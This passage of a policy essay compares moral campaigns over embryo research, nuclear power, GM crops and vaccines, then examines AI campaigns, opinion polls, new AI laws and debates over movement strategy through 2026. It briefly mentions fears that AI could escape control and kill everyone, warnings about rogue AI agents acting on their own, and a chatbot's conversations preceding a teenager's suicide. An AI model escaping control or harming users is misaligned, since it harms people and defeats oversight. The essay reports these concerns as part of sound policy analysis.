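Germany does not fit the theory well. It has a large Christian Democratic party, yet its parliament settled the import of stem cells in a free vote. An essay from AICGS (2011), a research institute on German–American relations, also finds that Germany does not fit the simple contrast between a religious America and a secular Europe. Hurka (2018) tries to improve the theory by asking whether parties or individual members of parliament decide. Some countries have religious parties but still settle moral disputes in parliament, while others have intense party fights over morality without a religious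 divide. The revised theory describes more countries correctly but no longer makes a simple prediction. Both versions explain little about reactors or maize, where religion seldom divided the parties.

Other researchers emphasize who gets to decide. As long as people regard an issue as technical, a small circle of specialists can control it. Opponents who present it differently can take it to a court, a legislature or a rival agency. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, argue that such moves can reverse policy dramatically. Their main example of a "policy monopoly" that collapsed is American nuclear power. For years the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. During the 1970s Congress moved regulation to a separate agency, and courts and states began to intervene.

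Moving a decision to a different body does not always change the outcome much. Mayor Vellucci took the regulation of recombinant DNA from a national agency to the Cambridge city council, and the city ended up with nearly the same rules, now legally binding. Whether a workable system exists before the dispute begins seems to matter more. McManigal (2013) reached this conclusion in *Controlling Controversial Science* after more than 40 interviews about GM crops and stem cells in Britain and the United States. When protests against GM food began in the 1990s, American agencies had been working within a flexible framework since 1986. Britain's embryo law provided a similar framework for stem cells. By contrast, European officials had only an unfinished system for GM crops, American officials had no comparable structure for embryo research, and policy became restrictive in both cases.

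Van Zwanenberg's *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy* shows how the European system failed. In the 1990s Britain approved a herbicide-tolerant rapeseed. Denmark and Austria objected that farmers might spray more herbicide, and Denmark, which gets its drinking water from groundwater, was trying to reduce contamination. British advisers had set this possibility aside because they considered it a matter of farm management. The European Commission overruled the objectors, and several countries later banned crops it had approved. The European Union then gave its new food-safety authority a larger role in assessing crops, which van Zwanenberg thinks made the disputes worse. The Danish worry was about a physical hazard, so a broader definition of risk could have covered it.

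The weakness of this explanation is that an early framework can explain why a policy persists, but not why a country chose it. Britain had a system for licensing stem-cell research because MPs had already voted to allow work on embryos. Germany passed an embryo law with opposite rules in the same year and has kept to it just as firmly.

Jasanoff traces countries' different choices about regulating genetic engineering to national habits of deciding whom to trust. American officials concluded that they should regulate the products of genetic engineering, British officials continued to worry about the process, and Germans wanted a law for the whole enterprise. American agencies choose advisers mainly for technical skill and defend their decisions with numbers, because opponents can easily sue. Elsewhere, advisers more often represent groups such as industry and labour.

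National habits of trust do not determine outcomes, because Britain and the United States each responded differently to embryo research and GM food. *Citizens At Risk* (Jasanoff, 2002) describes how the House of Lords endorsed the creation of embryos for research in January 2001, while the US House of Representatives voted that July to ban all human cloning, including for medical research. The British resisted GM food and Americans were mostly relaxed about it, so a general trust in science, or fear of it, cannot explain both results. Jasanoff attributes the American position on embryos to the Republican Party's anti-abortion wing, which has little to do with how Americans choose experts. National habits seem to shape the form of a dispute more than its result. They also change slowly, so they can't explain why Germany adopted a nuclear phase-out, weakened it and restored it within a decade.

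### Whether people can see a benefit

New technologies usually have a political advantage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that their benefits tend to be concrete, quick and easy for someone to claim, while the harms are diffuse and come later. GM crops reversed this pattern for European shoppers, who got much the same food with an unfamiliar risk while farmers and seed companies stood to gain. British supporters of embryo research, by contrast, could point to couples who wanted children.

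The evidence is mixed on whether a visible benefit leads to permission and its absence to a ban. British shoppers had a reason to buy GM tomato purée because it was cheaper, and it sold well until supermarkets gave in to the wider protest. American shoppers gained no more from GM soybeans than Europeans did, but few objected. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that most did not know they were eating GM soybeans.

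Vaccines pose a special problem because a successful vaccine removes the disease that reminds people why they need it. Fear of smallpox led many Glasgow residents to get revaccinated in 1901, but vaccine exemptions kept rising in the United States even as measles returned. People evidently differ in the protection they want from the same danger.

### Eleven episodes compared

For embryo research, "tied to the hazard" in the table means that the line fits the reason its defenders gave.

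| Episode | Who moralized it | Line measurable and tied to the hazard? | Could an agency revise it? | Had parties taken sides? | Who visibly benefited from the technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Some scientists, local politicians, later churches | Yes | Yes | No | Scientists, later patients | Durable, well targeted, not polarized |
| British embryo law, 1990 | Religious opponents and patients' groups | Yes | Licences, but not the time limit | No | Infertile couples, families with inherited disease | Durable, well targeted, not polarized |
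| German embryo law, 1990 | Legislators mindful of Nazi medicine | Yes | No | No | Patients, mostly in prospect | Durable, well targeted, not polarized |
| US embryo funding ban, 1996 | Anti-abortion campaigners | Measurable, but misses private research | Only its interpretation | Largely | Patients, mostly in prospect | Ban durable but funding policy unstable, poorly targeted, polarized |
| Test-ban treaty, 1963 | Scientists and parents | Yes, for fallout | No | No | Armed forces | Durable, well targeted, not polarized |
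| Austrian nuclear ban, 1978 | Anti-nuclear campaigners | Measurable, loosely tied | No | Partly | Electricity users, indirectly | Durable, poorly targeted, division faded |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2002–2023 | Protesters, Greens, ethics commission | Measurable, loosely tied | No | Yes, until 2011 | Electricity users, indirectly | Weakened, then completed; poorly targeted; polarized for long periods |
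| EU rules on GM crops, 1990–2026 | Campaigners and small farmers | Tied to the technique | Single crops only | Mostly no | Farmers and seed companies | Durable, poorly targeted, countries divided |
| US rules on GM crops, from 1986 | A few campaigners | Partly | Yes | No | Farmers and seed companies | Durable, partly well targeted, not polarized |
| US school vaccine rules, to 2019 | Both sides | Mostly | Partly | Mostly no | Children, though the diseases were rare | Durable, mostly well targeted, little polarized |
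| US school vaccine rules, since 2021 | Both sides | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Children, as measles returned | Weakening in some states, mostly well targeted, polarized |

In three of the eleven episodes, parties had clearly or largely taken sides, and policy changed or began to change as power moved between them. In the other eight, the core of the rule held for decades. This link between party conflict and durability is more informative than the link between party conflict and polarization, which are almost the same thing.

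However, consensus among parties can also protect a poor rule. Austria's nuclear ban and Europe's GM rules both lasted without much party conflict, though neither closely matched the hazard.

Several durable rules also gave no agency the power to change the main limit they set. That power mattered more for correcting mistakes than for making rules last. American health officials relaxed the recombinant DNA guidelines by publishing notices, while the European Union needed eight years and a new law to undo most of the effect of a 2018 court ruling on gene editing.

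A limit that inspectors could measure was not enough on its own to keep a rule from being changed. The electricity allowances in Germany's 2002 phase-out law were as easy to check as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, but a later government still raised them. Differences in who benefited explain little about GM crops, because the same farmers and companies stood to gain on both sides of the Atlantic.

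### Pairs with similar moral intensity

The most useful comparisons are between places where people felt about equally strongly but got different results.

Britain and the United States both had powerful movements against embryo research, and expert bodies in both countries proposed a 14-day limit. Patients in both countries also hoped for the same treatments, which is evidence against the idea that a visible benefit decides the outcome. American patients' groups helped win majorities in Congress for more stem-cell funding, but President Bush vetoed the bills. The countries differed in their parties and institutions. British MPs voted as individuals on a complete licensing system, while American politicians, already divided over abortion, fought over a condition in an annual spending bill.

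Britain and Germany both passed laws on embryos in 1990, and the laws were nearly opposite. Both have lasted, so durability does not seem to depend on whether a law is permissive or prohibitive. The comparison is evidence against religious party conflict as a full explanation, since Germany's Christian Democrats were strong but did not turn the subject into a lasting party fight. It is also evidence against explanations that start with an existing regulator, because neither country had a statutory one before 1990. History probably matters more here, because Germans remembered what Nazi doctors had done in the name of research.

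Austria and Germany had similar movements against nuclear power and experienced the same shock from Chernobyl, but afterwards Austria's dispute ended while Germany's parties moved apart. A theory based on frightening events can't easily explain that difference. Austria's ban also lasted although the utilities had paid for a finished plant and lost it, which is hard to reconcile with Yandle's claim that a durable rule needs business support. David Collingridge's argument, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses at length, offers a better explanation. He argued that people know too little about a new technology to control it well, and that by the time they know more, powerful interests depend on it. Austria banned nuclear power before any reactor had run, whereas Germany was trying to close a whole industry, whose owners had good reason to wait for a friendlier government.

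The fourth comparison is within the United States, before and after the pandemic. Campaigners used much the same arguments about liberty, bodily purity and the duty to protect others in both periods, and the constitution, the courts and the religious gap between the parties hardly changed. Yet Republican support for letting parents refuse the measles vaccine more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. National habits, religious party conflict and institutional design were too stable to explain so quick a change. The more likely cause is that Covid-19 rules gave one party a reason to see compulsion as an attack on its own supporters. This comparison isolates the cause less well than the others, though, because moral feeling about vaccines may also have grown stronger.

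### What eleven cases cannot settle

The table has five columns of possible causes. Even if each column allowed only a yes or a no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the eleven episodes could cover at most eleven of them. That is too little information for any statistical method to separate the causes.

The causes also tend to occur together. British embryo research had a measurable limit, free votes, a specialist regulator and sympathetic patients, and any of these might have been the main cause of its outcome. The table also leaves out timing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies usually manage the risks of research more easily than those of a technology already in wide use. Recombinant DNA and embryo research were both laboratory work when the main rules appeared, while nuclear power was an established industry and GM crops were reaching the shops. Timing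 may explain the calmer outcomes as much as well-drafted rules do.

Many entries rest on judgement. For example, someone who thinks the American funding ban was meant only to spare taxpayers' consciences could call it well targeted. Numerical estimates can give a false sense of precision. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates how much protests raised the chance of various restrictions, based on a few hours of research on each. Its estimates are 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 30 to 50 for Europe's halt to GM approvals. Harrison acknowledges the method's limits, and a historian who had spent years on either case could defend quite different numbers.

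The table's largest gap is hazards that never became moral causes and that governments ignored. It covers only episodes that attracted both a moral argument and a rule, so it can show some of the damage that moral campaigns do but omits the damage from hazards nobody campaigned against. Kuran and Sunstein mostly warn about needless scares, but they accept that campaigns can also force attention to a real problem that officials have neglected. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal plants killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. Coal smoke had never aroused the dread that reactors did, and an earlier campaign against it might have saved many lives.

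## AI as a moral cause: opinion, campaigns and laws

By late 2026, people were campaigning against AI over human extinction, children's safety, jobs, art, local electricity and water, and the power of a few companies. In the United States, majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters want stricter rules, so the public has not polarized over regulation itself. Most of the laws came more from expert advice, security concerns or particular deaths than from the campaign about extinction, and all the laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will last.

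### From an open letter to resignations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. The letter warned of practical dangers but also made a moral claim, that "unelected tech leaders" had no right to make such decisions for everyone.

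In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. Their opposition is sensitive to consequences, because new evidence of safety could meet the first condition, though the second requires public consent, which no safety test can provide.

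Street protest has been small by comparison. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the main groups in late 2025, including PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, and the more confrontational Stop AI. A few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike that year to protest against the companies rather than governments. The head of PauseAI's American branch said its protests were often very small, whereas Greta Thunberg's school strikes drew more than a million people within a year.

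Religious leaders have mostly spoken about human dignity and work. Days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI posed a similar challenge. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On October 8 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal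 to staff at the companies building the most advanced models.

People can defend such an appeal by predicting that losing staff will slow the companies down. They can also argue that taking part is wrong even if someone else fills the job, which is closer to the protected values that Baron and Spranca studied.

Some company leaders have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That has not satisfied their critics. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wants Anthropic or OpenAI to stop without waiting for rivals.

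### Six different complaints

In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people trying to shape AI policy into six political groups. Sorting the campaigns by what their members think is wrong shows more clearly which laws each campaign would want.

| Moral claim | Who campaigns on it | What they mostly want |
|---|---|---|
| AI could escape control and kill everyone | Scientists, PauseAI, safety groups | A halt, or compulsory tests for the most capable models |
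| Chatbots harm children | Bereaved parents, child-safety groups | Age limits and duties on companies |
| Employers will discard workers | Unions | Contract terms and jobs reserved for people |
| Companies use artists' work without permission | Writers, musicians, illustrators | Consent and payment |
| Data centres take power and water from their neighbours | Local residents | Moratoria, or conditions on building |
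| A few companies are gaining too much power | Populists on the left and right | Limits on corporate influence |

A law that addresses one of these complaints may do nothing for the others. Testing whether a model can design weapons doesn't help an illustrator, and blocking a data centre in Ohio doesn't protect a teenager from a chatbot. The campaigns can also conflict. Gage describes a populist group that believes "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology" and wants to make accepting the industry's money politically damaging, while the main network of safety campaign groups received $40 million from Anthropic.

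The public has a wide range of worries about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick their top two concerns. Safety and security came first with 44%, followed by the economy and society with 35% each. The first category combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people mainly fear extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured that fear more directly and found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

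### What each party's voters want

Pollsters have asked Americans different questions about regulating AI. The University of Southern California asked 2,980 people in October 2026 whether the government was doing too little (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people wanted more regulation or less. Fox News asked voters in May to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A September poll asked about the pace of AI development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AI Policy Institute, a Washington research group, asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release (Miami Herald, *How do Democrats, Republicans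 feel about AI?*).

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | Millman |
| Government does too little to regulate data centres | 88% | 69% | Millman |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Support a formal review before release | 76% | 64% | Miami Herald |
| Put protecting the public ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara |
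| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The US should coordinate regulation with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Balara |

Democrats support AI regulation more strongly, but most Republicans want it too. Such agreement is unusual on a question about regulating business. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, the two parties' voters differed by at most 9 percentage points on what worried them about regulating AI, but by as much as 40 on regulating business in general.

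The parties disagree more about what else is at stake. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

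Question wording therefore matters a great deal. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but the question mentioned no drawback, so there was little obvious reason to say no. Quinnipiac found the same level of support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which is more impressive. Together, the Quinnipiac and Politico results suggest that Americans will accept slower progress more readily than a Chinese lead, although the two polls asked different people different questions.

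None of these results measures moral conviction. Someone can want stricter rules for AI without thinking AI is wrong, just as they can want stricter rules for lifts without objecting to lifts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to pause development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow development down. This fits de Mello and colleagues' finding that only a minority of people oppose AI whatever its consequences.

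### Lawmakers and donors

Neither party has a secure lead on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that voters preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. In Labow's September figures, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, however, found a significant Democratic lead.

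Members of Congress are also less divided on AI than one might expect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states regulating AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The averages were far apart only on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Yet 69% of Republicans told the University of Southern California that the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, so Republican lawmakers have moved away from their voters here.

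President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of China, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In Labow's poll, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI.

Donors are divided by company more than by party. According to Gage, the Leading the Future network, which opposes strict regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The Public First network, which Anthropic helped fund, supports binding rules on advanced AI. Each network has separate committees to back Democrats and Republicans.

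### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. AI was prominent in the campaign, but analysts disagree about how much it affected the results. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

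The polls seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered to voters. According to Hashim and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue when a New York Times/Siena poll let them give any answer. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI drove 1% of votes, according to the Republican pollster Cygnal. But 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and Reason based the headline of *It was a data center election after all* (2026) on a similar finding.

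Most of the gap arises because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call ten things a major factor. A voter angry about electricity bills might blame data centres and still tell a pollster that the main issue is the cost of living. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, who heard people complain less about any particular use of AI than about losing control of a fast-changing world.

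The candidates' results are hard to interpret because so many Republicans lost. Newsweek found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had favoured accelerating AI, but this means little without knowing what share of the winning Republicans had favoured it too. Two populist groups targeted ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost, but most of these candidates were Republicans.

Public First's record is more useful because the network backed candidates in both parties. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. Support from a safety group evidently did not protect Republicans from the national swing. The losses may leave fewer Republicans in Congress who campaigned on AI safety, which could divide the parties on the issue even if their voters still agree.

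Both parties campaigned against the technology industry. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). A Trump-backed group attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

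Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who ranked AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 21% in October. The resignations, the advertising and public warnings about rogue AI agents all happened in that period, so the poll can't show which had the most effect.

### Six rules and what drove them

| Rule | In force | Main driver | What triggers it | Who can change the trigger |
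|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier-model law | January 2026 | Expert advice, after a veto | Computing power used in training | State legislature |
| New York's frontier-model law | From January 2027 | Legislators, then California's example | Computing power used in training | State legislature |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable a year later | Officials and experts, after ChatGPT | Computing power, or a decision by the Commission | European Commission |
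| California's companion-chatbot law | January 2026 | Teenagers' deaths and parents' campaigns | What the chatbot does | State legislature |
| Local data-centre measures | Many approved in November 2026 | Residents' campaigns | Building a data centre | Voters or councils |
| US access to models before release | June 2026 | Security concerns | Not public | President |

**Frontier-model laws.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. People worried about extinction had campaigned for it. Newsom objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous, then asked a group of academics for advice. The law he signed in September 2025 follows much of their advice. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and bars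 them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had her state's law rewritten to resemble California's.

California's law still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the kind of measure Newsom had criticized. Like Europe's rules on breeding methods, the threshold depends on how developers made the product. It is easy to check but will go out of date. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same ability, a model just over the threshold today could have an equally capable successor below it next year. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

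California's law has lasted less than a year, and New York's has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to tell whether either will last. Both passed in states that Democrats control, and the president's order against state AI laws is the most obvious threat to them.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators added most of the rules for these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The publication Transformer credits safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies with the requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

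The Commission can change that number, add a dangerous model that falls below it, or exempt a model whose developer shows that it doesn't pose such risks, so this is the easiest of the three frontier laws to keep matched to the hazard. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge them. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the Act.

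In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for new laws. A 2025 California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not a person. Families can sue companies that break the law.

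On the day Newsom signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using such chatbots. A moral campaign about children therefore produced a rule about dangerous conversations instead of a general ban. The law is fairly well targeted because it applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship and exempts those that only handle customer service. The reminder every three hours is cruder, since a harmful conversation can take ten minutes. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it too is untested, though neither party has an obvious reason to repeal a law meant to protect children.

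Moral and local campaigning has shaped rules on data centres more directly than any other AI rules. On November 3, 2026, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Merchant, quoting the news site Semafor, reports that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large companies seeking tax breaks.

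Perry's approach addresses the neighbours' complaints more precisely, because a data centre that meets reasonable conditions may do little harm. Edgewater's ban excludes even one that would pay for its own electricity and use hardly any water. Neither measure is well suited to protecting people from dangerous AI, since a company can train the same model elsewhere, but refusals in enough places could slow the whole industry. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity. The votes took place only a month ago, and many moratoria are meant to expire. The charter ban should be harder to undo, because residents would have to vote again.

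**Federal access before release.** In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Around June 10 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government acted for national security reasons, and public campaigns played little visible part.

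Examining finished models could identify dangerous ones better than counting the calculations used to train them. But in November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not explain how the process worked, so outsiders can't judge whether it catches the right models. The framework is also too new to judge whether it will last, and its legal basis is weak. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included reporting requirements for advanced models, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office.

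A statute would be harder to reverse. Hashim expects Congress to pass one in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim expects it to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill with sponsors from both parties. It would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. The Democrats may also disagree on what to pass, because they won with very different kinds of candidates and little consensus on AI (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*).

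## The argument over how to frame AI safety

Supporters of an AI testing law have disagreed since at least 2023 about how to argue for one, and they will have to choose an approach if Congress takes up such a law in 2027. One camp wants to present AI as an injustice and build a mass movement. Another fears that a movement would demand the wrong rules and turn one political party against the right ones.

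### Anger as a way to mobilize

Harrison, who estimated how much past protests achieved, also studied Europe's campaign against GM crops for lessons about AI. Harrison mainly advised stressing injustice, because reasoned arguments about future risks rarely get people to act. Crop protesters blamed the seed company Monsanto, while AI protesters tended to blame capitalism or an arms race. Harrison thought AI protesters should blame AI companies instead, for instance for admitting that AI might kill everyone and building it anyway.

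Harrison drew a similar lesson from a dispute over cooling the planet with reflective particles. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned a test flight over northern Sweden. The Saami Council, an Indigenous organization, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the researchers cancel it. The press often described the dispute as Indigenous people against a powerful American university backed by Bill Gates. Harvard's advisory committee soon put the flight on hold.

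Both campaigns achieved what the protesters wanted, but they were less successful at targeting actual dangers. Europe's crop rules covered a gene-edited plant but exempted a chemically mutated one with the same trait. The Harvard flight would have released no particles, so stopping it prevented no physical harm, although its opponents were worried about where the research would lead. Anger at a company attracts attention, but it doesn't help identify which crops or AI models are dangerous.

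Harrison finds the fears about AI more credible than those about GM food, and a crude restriction does more good when the hazard is real. A pause that stopped nine harmless models could easily be worthwhile if it also stopped a catastrophic one. But a campaign allied with artists, as Harrison proposes, might not stop the catastrophic model, because a company that paid artists for their work could go on training it with their approval.

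The message experiments partly support Harrison. Moral arguments persuaded people no better than practical ones, but they raised moral conviction, which is associated with activism. An appeal to injustice may therefore be more useful for recruiting volunteers than for changing minds.

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller describes a non-violent movement that would work through culture and the economy as well as politics. He expects stigma to deprive the industry of talent, money and status faster than laws could restrain it. A commenter on the essay predicted that the outrage would be misdirected, because misuse of less capable AI would provoke it while most of the danger lay elsewhere. The local votes against data centres in 2026 partly support this prediction.

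### Whether rules need a movement

PauseAI's leaders argue that politicians convinced by experts may still do nothing, because no voters are asking for action. They say a member of the European Parliament told them in early 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more public support. They call the pause a means rather than an end, and chose it because a movement needs one clear demand. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues that a pause must become politically plausible even if governments eventually choose something else.

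AI safety campaigns have difficulty recruiting people. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, contrasts this with a small town in Pennsylvania where more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data centre. The essay's main evidence is a trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest. In March 2026 the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention. The index ranks the topics, but it doesn't show how many more people each would bring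 to a campaign.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend starting with nearby harms, but public pressure over water bills, for example, tends to produce rules about water. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore and that experts write the rules. It cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign after the death of Molly Russell, whom Instagram had shown harmful content, began with children and social media but contributed to a much broader law, which ministers and the regulator can extend.

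The division of labour worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents turned scientists' rules for recombinant DNA into law, but there both groups were discussing the same hazard. A parent worried about a chatbot and a researcher worried about losing control of AI have different hazards in mind, so somebody would have to persuade the parent's allies to support rules for both.

### The fear of backlash

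The researcher Stephen Clare argued in 2023 that a pause might be good policy but was bad politics. He thought campaigners should learn from opponents of new housing, who can block much of it through planning rules without calling for a ban. Campaigners could similarly ask that companies prove an unusually powerful model safe before releasing it. Critics replied that if nobody can yet prove this, the requirement amounts to a pause. They are right about the immediate effect, but a company could satisfy Clare's rule by producing the proof, whereas a government would have to decide to lift a pause.

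The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argues that useful AI policy keeps changing, while members of a movement see a change of demands as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, would have been defending an unworkable policy by 2025.

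Leicht also expects populists to take over any such movement, and opponents to blame careful experts for its excesses. He worries that organizers would make real public support look manufactured, and he attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote to preserve state AI laws partly to opposition that senators believed was genuine. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned on child sexual abuse material.

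His point about outdated demands fits Europe's crop rules, which took eight years to catch up with gene editing. But rules written by experts go out of date too. Officials and specialists put the 10²⁵ threshold into European law, and it will stay useful only if the European Commission updates it.

Experts who avoid protest may still be attacked. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, after a researcher's widely shared resignation that September, social media accounts accused former employees and safety groups of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes. Industry insiders and political groups helped spread the claim. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI, which is the weakness Leicht expected opponents to exploit, but the targets included people speaking from their own experience inside the companies.

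Violence is a more serious worry. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and PauseAI condemned the attack. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that at about the same time, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism produced little violence against oil executives. A few attacks are not enough to test either argument, but the Indiana shooting shows that the anger doesn't come only from warnings about extinction.

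People also disagree about whether partisan support would harm the cause of AI safety. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that when a politician adopts a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause does not suffer. For example, it cites right-wing social media users who praised Senator Bernie Sanders for opposing Flock surveillance cameras. School vaccination is a counterexample, since many Republicans turned against a popular requirement after the pandemic led them to associate mandates with their opponents.

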